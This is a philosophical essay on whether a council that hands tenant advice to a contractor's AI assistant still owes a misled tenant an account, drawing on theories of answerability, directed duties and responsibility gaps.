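# Whether Someone Still Owes an Answer When an Error Passes Through Automated Systems

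## What it means to owe someone an answer

A person is answerable for something when others can properly ask for her reasons and expect her to justify what she did, excuse it or acknowledge it. The idea belongs to the theory of moral responsibility, though its roots are political. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Responsibility* recounts that the word "responsibility" took hold in European languages only at the end of the eighteenth century, in debates about representative government, or government that answers to the people. Philosophers later applied it to free will and blame. David Shoemaker (2020), in *Responsibility*, listed theories from (a) to (z), called the list partial, and concluded that the theories do not all try to answer the same question.

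When an organisation hands a task to a contractor, and the contractor hands most of it to software, a mistake can affect someone without it being clear who made it. Whether anyone still owes that person an answer depends partly on what it means to owe one.

In a hypothetical case, a tenant who wants to appeal against a housing decision asks the assistant on her council's website how long she has. The assistant replies that she has 60 days, but the limit is 28. She appeals on day 40, and the council refuses the appeal as late.

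The wrong number reached the tenant through several steps. An officer at the council had left a superseded page online, and the index, the stored copy of the site that the assistant searches, included that page. A retrieval step, which picks out stored passages that match a question, selected it, and a language model wrote the reply from it. A contractor had assembled these parts into a system, which the council published on its site. Nobody meant to mislead the tenant. The council is the delegator, the party that handed over the task of telling tenants about appeals. The tenant is the affected party, and everyone and everything between the two, from the officer to the model, is an intermediary.

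### What an answer is, and what resembles it

Suppose the tenant complains and the contractor sends her the system's complete log. She can see when the index copied the page, which passage the retrieval step selected and what text the model produced. She now knows how the number 60 reached her screen, but she still has no answer. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, explains that an eyewitness gives a detached report of what happened, while someone who answers for her conduct has to say what she saw in favour of it. Angela Smith (2012), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, similarly points out that asking why someone is so short is at most a request for causes, because a person's height doesn't depend on their reasons.

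In one respect, this makes an answer easier to give than a full explanation. A council that cannot say why the retrieval step ranked the old page above the current one can still tell the tenant why it trusted an assistant with legal deadlines, what checks it made, and that it accepts its part in her missing the deadline. Kiener separates answerability from explainability on this ground, and adds that a short acknowledgement or an apology may be enough where the facts are already clear. The council may also want to calm her down or protect its reputation, but these motives don't determine whether it owes her an answer. Kiener (2023), in *Varieties of answerability*, ties the call for an answer to the link between the conduct and the person's moral agency, whatever good the answer might do.

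An act is attributable to someone when it expresses that person's character or values. If the officer left the page up because he thinks tenants who miss deadlines deserve the consequences, the omission reveals something about him, and people may think less of him for it. If he overlooked one page among hundreds, the omission reveals very little about him, but the tenant can still ask him why the page stayed up.

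Accountability means being open to blame, sanction or other consequences once others have heard and judged the answer. The council could discipline the officer, withhold money from the contractor, or do both without the tenant ever hearing a reason, so a sanction does not prove that anyone has answered her. The legal philosopher John Gardner draws the same distinction in *The Mark of Responsibility*. He takes the basic sense of responsibility to be the ability to offer justifications and excuses. Consequential responsibility is having to bear the unwelcome results of a wrong or mistake, which may be someone else's. The distinction is not perfectly clean, because Gardner counts a duty to apologise among the consequences, whereas for Kiener an apology is sometimes the answer itself.

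Liability is a legal duty to compensate or to undergo punishment. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a driver whose car hire contract may oblige her to pay part of the repair bill for an accident that was not her fault. She owes money but may have nothing to justify. Someone can also owe an answer without being liable. Even if no law gave the tenant a remedy, she could still ask the council to answer for what its assistant told her. Smith, in *Deep Responsibility*, allows that legal and professional penalties, unlike answerability, may require that the person had a fair opportunity to avoid them.

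### One kind of responsibility or three

Philosophers disagree about whether these distinctions mark different kinds of moral responsibility. Shoemaker (2011), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, argued that there are three kinds, and that theories in the line of T. M. Scanlon run attributability and answerability together and neglect accountability. In a later book he gave each kind its own object and its own emotions. The scheme looks like this, with the officer's omission as the example:

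| Kind of responsibility | What others assess | Typical responses | Question about the officer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributability | Character | Admiration, disdain | Does this show that he does not care about tenants? |
| Answerability | Judgment | Approval, disapproval | Why did he leave the page up rather than take it down? |
| Accountability | Regard for others | Gratitude, anger | Did he slight the people who would rely on it? |

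The argument for separating kinds of responsibility rests on people who seem to qualify for one and not another. According to Talbert's (2016) review of Shoemaker's *Responsibility from the Margins*, a psychopath can be cruel, and so deserve disdain, while being largely unable to see other people's interests as reasons. Asking him why he did one thing rather than another achieves little. Shoemaker also suggests that some autistic people can compare reasons well but have difficulty with the empathy that accountability requires, and that the reverse is true of some adults with mild intellectual disabilities.

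Smith (2012) argues that answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility. She objects that attributability would make people responsible for too much. Obsessive-compulsive disorder shapes a person's motives as deeply as any value does, yet most people do not think someone with the disorder is responsible for it. A speaker who calls Joe a coward for not visiting an injured friend in hospital takes it back on learning that Joe has the disorder. On Smith's reading, the speaker does so because they no longer think Joe is answerable.

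Smith discusses accountability using two of Shoemaker's stories about a married couple. In the first, George gives Martha her least favourite flowers every anniversary, and she is quietly disappointed. In the second, Martha discovers that George has been having affairs and swings a golf club at him. Shoemaker used the first story to illustrate answerability and the second to illustrate accountability. Smith changes the first story so that Martha finally loses patience about the flowers and tells George so, with resentment. George has done exactly what he did in the original version, so it is hard to see how the kind of responsibility he bears could have changed. Smith concludes that disappointment, resentment and reproach lie on one continuum, and that the fitting response depends on how serious the failure was, on the relationship, and perhaps on the critic's own moral standing.

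The flowers example is a good objection to defining accountability by how the injured party reacts. It is a weaker objection to the later version of the theory, which distinguishes kinds of responsibility by capacity, because a person who can weigh reasons but cannot take up another's feelings differs from other people however anyone reacts to her. Talbert doubts that version too. People stay angry with the dead, and with committed torturers from whom they expect no recognition, so perhaps anger does not need a target who can feel its point. The dispute is open, and Smith concedes that she and Shoemaker cannot settle part of it by trading examples.

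For the tenant, little hangs on it at the stage of asking. Both philosophers understand answerability as openness to a demand for reasons, and both connect it to the agent's judgment. A council is a fair candidate: the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that suitably organised groups can set out how and why they decided on a policy. The difference shows at the next step, from "the council owes her an answer" to "she may fittingly be angry with the council". If Smith is right, that step needs only a broken norm and the ordinary ethics of blame. If Shoemaker is right, the council must also be capable of regard for her, and it is far from obvious that an organisation can feel what a refused appeal is like. It might then be answerable without being accountable in his sense. (Penalties are another matter, since a regulator can fine a body that feels nothing.)

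The officer is the harder case for both of them. If asked why he left the page up, he may truthfully say that he had no reason and simply forgot. Smith's view can stretch to cover this, because she thinks that what people fail to notice generally reflects what they think matters. *Answerability Without Reasons* (O'Brien, 2021) argues instead that people answer to practical standards, and that acting for reasons is not what makes them answerable. O'Brien writes about intentional action, so applying the idea to forgetting extends it, but it suits the officer. The standard would be that whoever replaces a deadline removes the old one, and he can answer to it without pretending that he deliberated.

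### What "owed" adds

Being answerable is still different from owing someone an answer. Smith says that an answerable person is open to demands for justification "in principle", a phrase she chose to allow for cases where nobody is in a position to make the demand. To say that the council owes the tenant an account is also to say that the tenant is the person who may ask for it.

The standard analysis comes from law. In *Some Fundamental Legal Conceptions as Applied in Judicial Reasoning*, the American jurist Wesley Hohfeld (1913) treated a right in the strict sense, or claim, as one side of a relation whose other side is a duty. In his example, reproduced in notes from Pomona College, X has a right that Y stay off X's land, which is equivalent to Y having a duty towards X to stay off. Moral philosophers speak similarly of directed duties. In an example from de Kenessey (2024), someone who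 stomps on your sand castle has done wrong and has also wronged you.

In *Bipolar Obligation*, Stephen Darwall holds that one person is obligated to another if and only if the other has the authority, as an individual and at her own discretion, to demand performance and to hold the first person to account. In *Why Obligations Can't Be Bipolar (Directed) All the Way Down*, he also describes a representative authority that anyone has, as a member of the moral community, to hold people to their moral obligations. The tenant's neighbour or a local reporter can use this representative authority to criticise the council for putting wrong deadlines on its site. Only the tenant can demand an answer as the person the council misled, and only she can decide to let the matter drop.

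Gardner resists the idea that responsibility is always responsibility to someone. He argues that a person who gives a good account of herself could give the same one to a judge, to friends in the pub or to strangers on the bus, and that its quality does not depend on whether any of them accepts it. He takes the fact that trials are public as evidence for this. But he also grants that the law gives particular people, such as the plaintiff in a civil suit, the right to bring someone to account. The two points seem compatible. The tenant has a special power to demand an account from the council, but her acceptance does not make it a good one, so the council cannot do its duty with a story that satisfies her if that story would embarrass it in front of anyone who knew the facts.

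A more awkward objection, which Attie-Picker makes in *Against the Entitlement Model of Obligation*, is that X can have an obligation to Y without Y having an entitlement against X. Gratitude illustrates this: a man ought to thank a stranger who pulled him from a river, but it would be odd for her to insist on it. If giving an account were like giving thanks, the council ought to give the tenant one, but she would have no standing to demand it. Her standing therefore needs a separate basis, which is that she asked the council's assistant a question, relied on the reply, and lost her appeal as a result. Kiener likewise gives the right to seek an answer particularly to those harmed by the conduct.

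### Owing an answer without being at fault

None of this assumes that the council did anything blameworthy. A demand for reasons comes before any judgment of them, and some reasons turn out to be good. In Smith's formula, an answerable person is open to criticism if her conduct violates a norm, so she can be answerable without deserving criticism.

Gardner's account of excuses shows why giving an answer does not mean admitting blame. Suppose someone wanders onto a film set, mistakes the staged violence for a real attack and injures an actor in supposed self-defence. The injury was not justified, but it is excused because the fear was reasonable. To offer that excuse, the person has to speak as someone who acts on reasons and can state them. Offering it therefore asserts responsibility in the basic sense while resisting blame. Similarly, if the council had checked its pages every month and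 a careful reviewer had missed the old one, that might excuse the council entirely. The tenant would still have been entitled to hear the excuse, and she could not have known it was good until somebody gave it.

A person who is not to blame for a harm can still have other duties because of it. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John slips in Jane's shop and breaks a vase. Many people think he is not to blame but should still make some recompense. Kiener goes further and holds that a person who took all proper care can owe an answer for harm she had a duty to guard against.

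Even so, organisations often treat a request for reasons as an accusation, and penalties encourage this. Gardner notes that heavy penalties can make it unreasonable for a defendant to face up to a wrong. A council that expects a lawsuit may decide it is safest to answer the tenant with the log.

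## Three different claims about what survives delegation

Someone who hears that the council sent the tenant a log may say that a council can't escape its responsibilities by buying software. Most people would agree, but they wouldn't all mean the same thing. One person means that somebody, at the council or elsewhere, must owe the tenant an account. Another means that the council itself must owe one, whatever the contractor also owes. Someone who has watched each organisation in a chain describe its own part as small may mean that the involvement of others doesn't reduce what the council owes.

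The three claims about what survives delegation are the existence claim, the persistence claim and the no-dilution claim. People can easily argue for one and then rely on another, but any one of them can be false while the other two are true.

### The claims in words and symbols

Write $O(x,a)$ for "$x$ owes the affected party $a$ an account". The existence claim is that, whatever route an action takes, someone owes an account to the person it reaches:

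$$\text{for every route } r \text{ and every party } a:\quad R(r,a) \rightarrow \exists x\, O(x,a)$$

Here $R(r,a)$ means that an action reaches $a$ along route $r$, and $\exists x$ means "there is at least one $x$ such that". The formula does not specify who $x$ is.

The persistence claim is about a particular party. A delegator $d$ goes on owing an account after delegating, whoever else comes to owe one:

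$$D(d) \wedge S(d,a) \rightarrow O(d,a)$$

$D(d)$ means that $d$ delegated the task, and $S(d,a)$ means that $d$ would have owed an account to $a$ if $d$ had done the task directly with the same result. The second condition is needed because delegation cannot preserve a duty that would never have existed.

The no-dilution claim concerns how much each contributor owes. Let $w(x,C)$ stand for how full an account $x$ owes when $C$ is the set of contributors, with $x$ among them. If a newcomer $y$ joins while the conduct, knowledge and role of $x$ stay as they were, then:

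$$w(x,\, C \cup \{y\}) \;\geq\; w(x,\, C)$$

The measure $w$ is a simplification, since nobody has a scale for measuring accounts. Still, the tenant can tell the difference between a full explanation of why the council trusted the assistant and a single line of regret.

To see that the claims are independent, imagine three different moral rules and apply each to the tenant.

| Imagined rule | Existence | Persistence | No-dilution |
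|---|---|---|---|
| A contract can pass the whole duty to the contractor | True | False | True |
| Only those who took on the task of advising tenants owe an account | False | True | True |
| Everyone involved owes an account, but a smaller one as more join | True | True | False |

Under the contract rule, the tenant can demand an account only from the contractor, so existence holds and persistence fails. No-dilution also holds, because the council's duty ended when the contract transferred it, not because another contributor arrived. If the contractor later uses a hosting firm without transferring any duty to it, the contractor owes the tenant as much as before.

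In a version of the story for the second rule, the tenant asks a general-purpose chatbot that the council never commissioned, and the chatbot finds the old page on a hobbyist's site. Neither the chatbot's maker nor the hobbyist took on the task of advising tenants, so under this rule nobody owes her anything and the existence claim fails. The persistence claim still holds because no one delegated that task, and the no-dilution claim holds because nobody's account got smaller.

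Under the last rule, the account the council owes can shrink from several pages to one line as a contractor, a hosting firm and a model supplier become involved. The council always owes something, which is all persistence requires. But anyone who accepts such a rule has to explain why the account never shrinks to nothing. If it can, a long enough chain would make persistence false, and then existence as well.

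### Why existence is not a truism

Formal work on group decisions gives a reason to be careful about the existence claim, even though it looks the hardest of the three to deny. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, count an agent as responsible for a bad outcome only if some action available to that agent would have prevented it, whatever the others did. A decision procedure has a gap if the outcome can occur with nobody responsible in this sense, and diffusion if it can occur with more than one agent responsible.

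Their example of a gap comes from the death penalty. In many US states, a prisoner escapes execution only if the clemency board and the governor both support clemency. Suppose both refuse, and a DNA test later shows that the prisoner was innocent. Neither could have saved him alone, so neither is responsible by this definition, even if the board decides first. In their example of diffusion, two factories share a river, and the fish die only if both pollute. Either factory could have saved the fish by not polluting, so both are responsible. Diffusion differs from dilution because the definition doesn't reduce either factory's responsibility on account of the other.

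Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, reach a stricter result for another class of procedures. When everyone has perfect information, a procedure has no gap if and only if it is an "elected dictatorship", meaning that every path the decision can take includes a step at which one agent can settle the outcome either way. A council, a contractor and a model supplier will rarely be arranged like that. Jiang and Naumov point out that the result does not extend to every kind of procedure, and find many ordinary ones without gaps.

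None of this refutes the existence claim about answerability. The board and the governor each had reasons for refusing, and the prisoner's family can ask each to explain them, even though neither could have changed the outcome alone. But the case shows that "someone must be responsible" can be false on a clear meaning of "responsible", so anyone defending the existence claim has to say which meaning they intend and argue for it.

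People can also remove a gap by changing the procedure. In another of the paper's examples, Ann, Bob and Charles are choosing costumes for a salsa competition, and Ann's must match one of the men's. If all three choose at once and Ann matches neither man, none of them could have guaranteed a match, so there is a gap. If Ann chooses last, she can always match one of them, so she alone is responsible for a mismatch. Such arrangements are not easy to find in general. Jiang and Naumov prove that, even when each agent acts once and in a fixed order, checking a procedure for gaps is $\Pi_3$-complete, a level of difficulty for which computer scientists expect no efficient method.

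*A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) treats the existence of someone who owes an answer as something for public bodies to bring about. It requires them to maintain structures that attribute all responsibility for their outcomes to human beings, including outcomes that depend on vendors, consultancies or AI. This requirement would have little point if responsibility fell to someone anyway. But if a council has no such structure, someone may still owe the tenant an account, even if she cannot find out who.

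### Walton's general statement

That possibility is central to the most explicit general version of the existence claim, Luke Walton's *The Invariant of Answerability* (2026). Walton, an independent researcher, holds that whenever an action reaches someone, that person is due an account. He calls answerability "route-indefeasible", meaning that no way of routing the action defeats it. In his view, only the person due the account can release anyone from giving it.

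The paper is a three-page working paper from June 2026 that has not been peer reviewed. It lists five claims and leaves the arguments for them to a full paper, which does not seem to have appeared by early October 2026. Even so, Walton's *The Captured Oracle* (2026) refers readers to the working paper for the general defence, and his *Building Answerable AI* (2026) treats denial of the claim as already refuted. Walton also discloses a commercial interest. He founded Surmado, which, according to his PhilPeople profile, builds systems to coordinate AI components for small businesses. His claim puts duties on his own firm, but a firm that offers well-documented AI may also gain if customers think they cannot shed the duty to answer.

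The paper usefully distinguishes between whether an account is due and where anyone can demand it. Suppose the contractor has gone out of business and the council's complaints form leads back to the same assistant, so the tenant has nowhere to take her question. Walton holds that she is still owed an account, much as a borrower who moves house without leaving an address still owes the money. The alternative is unattractive because an organisation could end its duties by making itself hard to reach.

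The distinction can preserve an existing obligation to give an account, but it can't show that the obligation existed, just as a missing borrower doesn't prove that anyone took out a loan. It also conflates who owes the tenant an account with where she can go to ask for one. The council might still owe her an account even if only the contractor's staff answer the phone.

### Socrates on writing

Walton traces the problem back to Plato's *Phaedrus*, a dialogue about love, rhetoric and writing. Socrates tells how the Egyptian god Theuth presented his invention, letters, to King Thamus as an aid to wisdom, and how the king replied that they would give people only the appearance of wisdom. Socrates then compares writing to painting. Painted figures look alive but stay silent when questioned, and written words only repeat themselves. When people treat a text badly, it "always needs its father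 to help it", in Harold North Fowler's translation for *Plato in Twelve Volumes* (1914).

Walton thinks a written text leaves a reader's demand for an answer unmet, because it contains a claim but nobody is present to defend it. He thinks AI systems have changed this because they respond. If the tenant had questioned the old web page, it would have gone on showing 60 days. If she asks the assistant whether it is sure, it may apologise, give a reason, or correct the number to 28. She could easily mistake that response for the council's answer, when nobody at the council has considered her question yet.

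The comparison describes well how a person can receive something that only looks like an answer. The assistant can produce text that reads like a justification, but it does not contain the council's reasons for trusting the assistant unless somebody at the council put them there.

The comparison is much weaker as support for the existence claim. Socrates has the father come to protect the text from unfair critics and mentions nothing that the father might owe a reader. The introduction to an edition of Plato's *Phaedrus* hosted by Wyoming Catholic College takes the complaint to be about knowledge, which only a mind can keep explaining in response to every challenge. A remark just before the painting passage even points the other way. When Phaedrus teases him for making up Egyptian stories, Socrates replies that people in older times were content to listen to an oak or a rock as long as it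 told the truth, whereas Phaedrus wants to know who is speaking. On that view, a tenant who got the right deadline would have little reason to complain, whatever its source.

### Neutrality about the foundations of ethics

Walton says his claim holds across "the whole metaethical space". Metaethics is the study of what moral claims are and what, if anything, makes them true. The positions in his paper range from treating answerability as a basic moral fact to treating it as a built-in part of practices that a working society cannot coherently give up. He doesn't rest his claim on either. This is sensible up to a point, because the tenant shouldn't have to settle the foundations of ethics before she writes to the council.

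But the claim is neutral among a narrower set of views than Walton suggests, because the views at both ends of that range already hold that people cannot escape answerability. An error theorist, who thinks that all moral claims are false, would reject the claim. So might someone who regards answering to each other as a useful convention that a society could change, perhaps to exempt automated mistakes.

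Another difficulty is that if answerability does belong to a practice, its extent presumably depends on what people in the practice expect of one another, and they don't expect an account of everything that reaches them.

### Testing the wording

The working paper's abstract begins with the idea that putting a machine between an agent and an outcome "changes who must answer for it". Read literally, this is the contract rule from the table, under which the council owed the account before and somebody else owes it now. A council that wanted to avoid answering the tenant could accept this claim in full and refer her to the contractor.

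*Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) defends a principle roughly like this. Under its "downstream principle", agents that can decide for themselves are responsible for their own choices, while users fully determine what other agents do. Whoever integrates a language model into an agent is responsible for accepting the model's reply and acting on it, and the agent's owner has ultimate responsibility. In the tenant's case, the contractor would answer for passing on the wrong number. Whether the council would also answer seems to depend on whether it counts as the owner, which is a procurement detail.

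Elsewhere Walton takes a position much closer to persistence. In *The Decision No One Authored* (2026) he argues that a person remains answerable for her act, even when this is obscured, because the act is hers. Even a machine able to answer for itself, he argues, would not be answering for her decision to use it. The two statements are consistent if they concern different acts. A machine may change who answers for the reply about the deadline, while the council still answers for its decision to let a machine give such replies. "Adds to those who must answer" or "may change who else must answer" would have been safer wording. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) avoids the problem by requiring the principal, its word for the delegator, to give the justification or excuse.

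Another difficulty is that the words "an account is owed" do not specify who owes it. In *The Captured Oracle*, Walton describes a case in which an AI agent acts in a person's place and the debt for the act "finds no bearer", since the agent cannot answer. This is impossible on Hohfeld's analysis, where a claim always comes with somebody's duty. If nobody has the duty, the tenant has a grievance but no claim. Walton then finds a bearer by turning to another act, the deployer's choice to release the system. This works for the tenant, because the council chose to put the assistant on its website. But it also means that an account is owed only if someone made an earlier choice they can answer for, which her loss alone does not guarantee.

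It would be strange to say that the council owes an account "whenever an action reaches a party". Its action reaches another resident who asks the assistant about bin collections and gets the right day. It reaches a second tenant who is told she has 14 days to appeal, when the limit is 28, and who hurries and wins. It also reaches someone who waits slightly longer than usual for the page to load.

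Walton could reply that the council is at least answerable to these people, since it can have reasons for harmless and helpful acts too, but he makes the stronger claim that it owes them an account. His companion paper has a narrower formula, "The wrong creates the debt", which excludes the cases of the bins and the slow page.

Requiring a wrong is a little too narrow, because a council with a good excuse may not have wronged the tenant but still owes her that excuse. Requiring only harm would be too broad. A shopkeeper who loses customers to a better shop next door is harmed, but she can't demand that her rival account for it. A better trigger is a setback to something that someone along the route had a duty to protect, such as the tenant's chance to appeal in time.

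The word "conserved" causes a different problem. Walton uses it to sum up the principle from his companion paper, but in physics a conserved quantity has a fixed total, so what one body gains another loses. None of the three claims requires a fixed total. If the contractor builds a faulty index, it comes to owe the tenant an account of the index, and the council still owes her one for relying on it. No-dilution is incompatible with a fixed total here, because if the contractor owes something and nobody else owes less, the total has gone up.

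### The narrowest versions

The existence claim need not cover everyone an action reaches. It can be limited to cases where a person suffers a setback to something that somebody along the route had a duty to protect, and where a person or organisation capable of giving reasons chose to set the route up. In those cases, at least one party owes her an account, and the presence of machines on the route does not by itself remove that obligation. This covers the tenant who used the council's assistant. It leaves open, as it probably should, whether the tenant who found the hobbyist's page through a general chatbot has a claim on anyone.

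The no-dilution claim depends mainly on holding the contributor's own part fixed. Suppose the officer's job included removing old pages, and the council then hires a web editor to do that instead. The officer now has less to account for, because his job has changed. If the council hires the editor for something else and leaves the officer's job alone, he owes what he owed before. The claim is narrow, since it says only that extra contributors don't change what someone owes unless they change what that person did, knew or undertook to do. It still allows a great deal of legitimate division of labour.

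Persistence should cover only the delegator's own part. If a council would have owed the tenant an account had its own staff told her 60 days, it still owes her one after delegating, until it gives that account or she releases it from the obligation. It has to explain why it handed over the task, why it chose this contractor and this system, what checks it made and what it did once it learned of the mistake. It need not explain every step inside the contractor's index, because the contractor is better placed to do that. A council could still dispute this narrower claim, for instance by pointing to a contract in which the contractor agreed to handle all complaints.

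## Why delegating a task may leave the duty to answer in place

A contract may make a contractor responsible for handling all complaints. Whether it also ends the council's own duty to answer the tenant depends on where that duty came from. Three arguments support the view that the duty remains, based on the harm the council helped to cause, what it already owed the tenant, and the fact that software cannot make a free choice of its own.

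### The lorry driver

The philosopher Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Sussman (2014), in *Is Agent-Regret Rational?*, adds that the driver is sober, attentive and travelling at a safe speed when the child darts out. Williams expected the driver to feel something like self-reproach anyway, and called this feeling agent-regret. On Sussman's reading, people feel it about bad results they caused but are not morally responsible for.

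Kiener uses the same case to argue that the driver is morally responsible after all, in a sense he calls strict moral answerability. A person is answerable for a harm if she caused or contributed to it and had a prior obligation to guard against harm of that type. Anyone who drives has an obligation to avoid hitting people, and this driver hit someone, so he must answer for it however careful he was. The word "strict" comes from law, but strict answerability differs from strict liability. Proof that the driver took care would not change what he had to pay or suffer under strict liability, but in Kiener's view it is a good answer and clears him of blame.

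Kiener's argument begins with Gardner's principle about reasons that people fail to act on. If a parent has a reason to take her children to the beach today and doesn't, the reason "does not evaporate", even if she was justified in staying at home. It becomes a reason to do the next best thing, such as going tomorrow, making it up to them in another way or at least apologising. Kiener agrees, and adds that someone who could dismiss a reason she had not acted on would not be treating herself as a person to whom reasons apply.

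The principle doesn't fit the driver neatly, because he fully met his obligation. Kiener replies that there is still a mismatch between what the driver's precautions were for and what happened. In Kiener's view, the next best thing cannot be for the driver to call the death bad luck and say it has nothing to do with him. Other philosophers have described that reaction as callous or appalling, and Kiener thinks it would further harm the family by disrespecting them. To avoid this, the driver has to answer to the family by acknowledging his part, explaining how the accident looked from his side, describing the care he took and assuring them that he respects their rights. Kiener holds that they can ask for this even if they already know all the facts and that he was careful, because they are entitled to hear it from him.

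The mismatch is easier to accept if the driver had a reason not to hit the child as well as a reason to drive carefully. He acted on the second but, through bad luck, failed to act on the first, so Gardner's principle applies directly. But this depends on whether people have reasons to succeed at things partly outside their control. Someone who thinks people can be morally required only to try will say that the driver has no unmet reason.

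### How much the driver's case supports

Kiener offers this as an inference to the best explanation rather than a conclusive argument. Such an inference accepts a claim because it explains something people already agree on better than the alternatives do. Here, people agree that a driver who shrugs off the death has behaved badly, so the argument's strength depends on how much better it explains that judgment than other accounts do. Kiener (2025), in *Moral responsibility and artificial intelligence*, presents the case as a paradox, in which three claims each look plausible but cannot all be true, and defends strict answerability as the most effective way out.

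David Enoch thinks the driver isn't responsible straight after the accident, but can and should make himself responsible by declaring that he is. If the same were true of the council, the tenant could demand nothing until the council chose to accept responsibility. Kiener once defended a similar view about autonomous weapons. He now suggests that taking responsibility need not create it from nothing, because the person was already strictly answerable. By taking responsibility, she gives others permission to hold her, in particular, to account.

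On a simpler view, the driver ought to speak to the family out of decency, but they have no right to insist on it, just as a rescuer has no right to insist on being thanked. Kiener replies that the accident put all the harm on one side, and that giving the family a right to demand an answer partly restores the balance. This shows why such a right would be valuable, but not quite that the family has it. Still, the decency explanation looks weak if the parents ask the driver what happened and he refuses to tell them. Most people would say he had wronged them, not merely been ungracious.

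Another worry is that demanding answers from blameless people amounts to blaming them. *Agent-regret, accidents, and respect* argues for blame-free ways of responding to people who cause harm by accident, and looks briefly to tort law and restorative justice for ideas. Strict answerability could be one such way, if those who ask for the answer will accept "I took every care" when it is true.

Shoemaker, who ties answerability to judgment, concludes by contrast that the driver is not answerable. On Kiener's account of Shoemaker's test, a harm reflects someone's judgment if she still endorses her reason for acting as she did, or if it makes sense for her to review her decision and change how she makes such decisions. The driver endorses no reason for hitting pedestrians and has nothing to change about how he makes decisions, so the harm does not reflect his judgment.

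Kiener replies that Shoemaker has the wrong condition for answerability. He holds that the driver is answerable because his own action caused a type of harm he had to guard against, whatever it reveals about his judgment. This mostly restates the disagreement, so the argument still depends on the intuition about the driver who shrugs. Kiener also has a fallback argument for critics who deny that strict answerability is real moral responsibility. He argues that if people had a fair and workable way to demand answers from one another, it's unclear why they would need any further kind of responsibility, except for blame where the answers revealed a fault.

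The dispute matters less for councils than for drivers. Kiener, in *Strict Moral Answerability*, lists the reasons people give for excusing the driver: he could not have foreseen the accident, he could not have prevented it when it happened, and his conduct had no other flaw. A council that puts an assistant on its website can rarely claim all three. It can nearly always review how it chose the system and checked its pages and find something to change, so it would also be answerable on Shoemaker's test. Strict answerability is needed only to hold answerable a council so careful that it would do exactly the same again.

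Applied to delegation, the argument runs as follows:

1. Anyone who contributes to a harm that she had an obligation to guard against must answer for it, with or without fault.
2. A delegator who had such an obligation before handing over a task still has it afterwards.
3. By handing over the task, the delegator contributed to the harm.
4. So the delegator must answer for the harm.

The driver's case supports the first premise, and the third is easy to grant for the tenant, who would not have asked the assistant if the council hadn't published it. A council with a good contract will deny the second premise, saying that guarding against wrong deadlines became the contractor's job. Kiener assumes that everyone who develops or uses an AI system shares a general obligation to guard against the risks that normally come with it, which is why he thinks AI produces an abundance of responsible parties.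 The lorry driver's case doesn't support that assumption, because he was driving the lorry himself.

### The debtor who sends someone else

A man who owes his neighbour £100 can send his sister with the money. If she hands it over, he has paid his debt. If she loses it on the way, he still owes the £100 and can't tell the neighbour to collect it from her, even if she promised her brother she would deliver it. She may have to explain herself to her brother, and perhaps repay him, but the neighbour never agreed to have her as his debtor.

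Replacing one debtor with another, which lawyers call novation, ordinarily needs the creditor's agreement. Without that rule, a debtor could name a penniless replacement and leave the creditor unpaid. The tenant faces the same danger if the contractor closes down.

Many duties that people owe to one another seem to work like this, and the idea gives a second argument for persistence:

1. The council owed its tenants correct information about appeals.
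2. Someone who owes another person something can have a third party provide it, but cannot make the third party the one who owes it unless that other person agrees.
3. The tenant agreed to no replacement.
4. So the council still owed her correct information when the assistant replied, and must account to her for failing to provide it.

If this is right, it fills the gap in the argument about harm by explaining why the council's obligation outlasts the contract. The contractor can take on a new duty to the tenant and can promise the council that it will deal with her complaint. But the council and the contractor can't cancel a claim that belongs to her. On Hohfeld's analysis, a claim against the contractor is different from a claim against the council, so replacing one with the other takes something away from her.

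However, the argument moves from a duty to inform, in the first premise, to a duty to answer, in the persistence claim. That step relies on the idea that a person who fails to provide what she owed must at least say why. This is close to Gardner's next best thing, and it is more secure here than it was with the driver, because the council has plainly failed to deliver something, whereas the driver had taken all the care anyone could ask of him.

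Once the council owes the tenant an account, it may want to send the contractor to give it. A hundred pounds is worth the same whether it comes from the sister or her brother, but an account has to contain the reasons of whoever owes it, and this difference helps the tenant. The contractor can explain the index, but not why the council trusted an assistant with legal deadlines, unless the council tells it. If the contractor apologises on its own behalf, the council still hasn't apologised. A solicitor or a press officer can deliver the council's answer, but only because it is still the council's answer.

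A defender of the contract has two better objections, one of which is about timing. When the council signed, it didn't owe this tenant an answer, because nothing had gone wrong yet. The contract might therefore have prevented the council from ever acquiring that duty, and nobody needs permission to avoid taking on a duty. This argument would work for a council that stayed out of the task altogether. If it told tenants from the start that an independent charity gives advice on appeals and that the council does not, a tenant given a wrong deadline would have to take it up with the charity. But this council put the assistant on its own website and invited tenants to ask it questions. It kept the task and changed who carried it out, so it already had a duty to inform tenants when it signed.

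The other objection is that public duties can move without anyone's consent. A legislature could transfer housing appeals to a regional body without asking a single tenant, and from then on the regional body would owe tenants the information. The second premise is therefore too strong as it stands. It should allow for reassignment by someone with authority over the duty as well as for agreement by the person owed. The council and its contractor don't gain that authority merely by signing a contract with each other. But the correction does make this part of the persistence claim depend on how a society assigns its public tasks. (Whether courts treat a particular duty as non-delegable is a further question of law.)

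The argument also applies only when a duty was owed to someone. It doesn't cover the tenant who relied on the general-purpose chatbot, because nobody owed her the information.

### When a delegate chooses

People often treat human delegates differently from tools because human delegates decide for themselves. In *Causation in the Law* (1959), the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré held that a second person's free, deliberate and informed act can break the causal connection between the first person's act and the harm. In one of their examples, someone drops a lit cigarette in bracken. The flames are about to die out when a stranger deliberately pours petrol on them, and the forest burns down. Hart and Honoré conclude that the stranger, not the smoker, caused the forest fire.

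This suggests a third argument:

1. A delegate breaks the link between the delegator and a harm only by making a free, deliberate and informed choice.
2. Software makes no such choice.
3. So a delegator who uses software stays linked to the harm, and must answer for it.

The argument overstates how much weaker an excuse it is to delegate a task to a machine than to a person. If a clerk had misread the page and told the tenant 60 days, he would have been mistaken about what he was doing. His act would not have been fully informed, so on Hart and Honoré's view it would not break the connection either. The difference appears only when a human delegate does harm on purpose, and few wrong deadlines come about that way.

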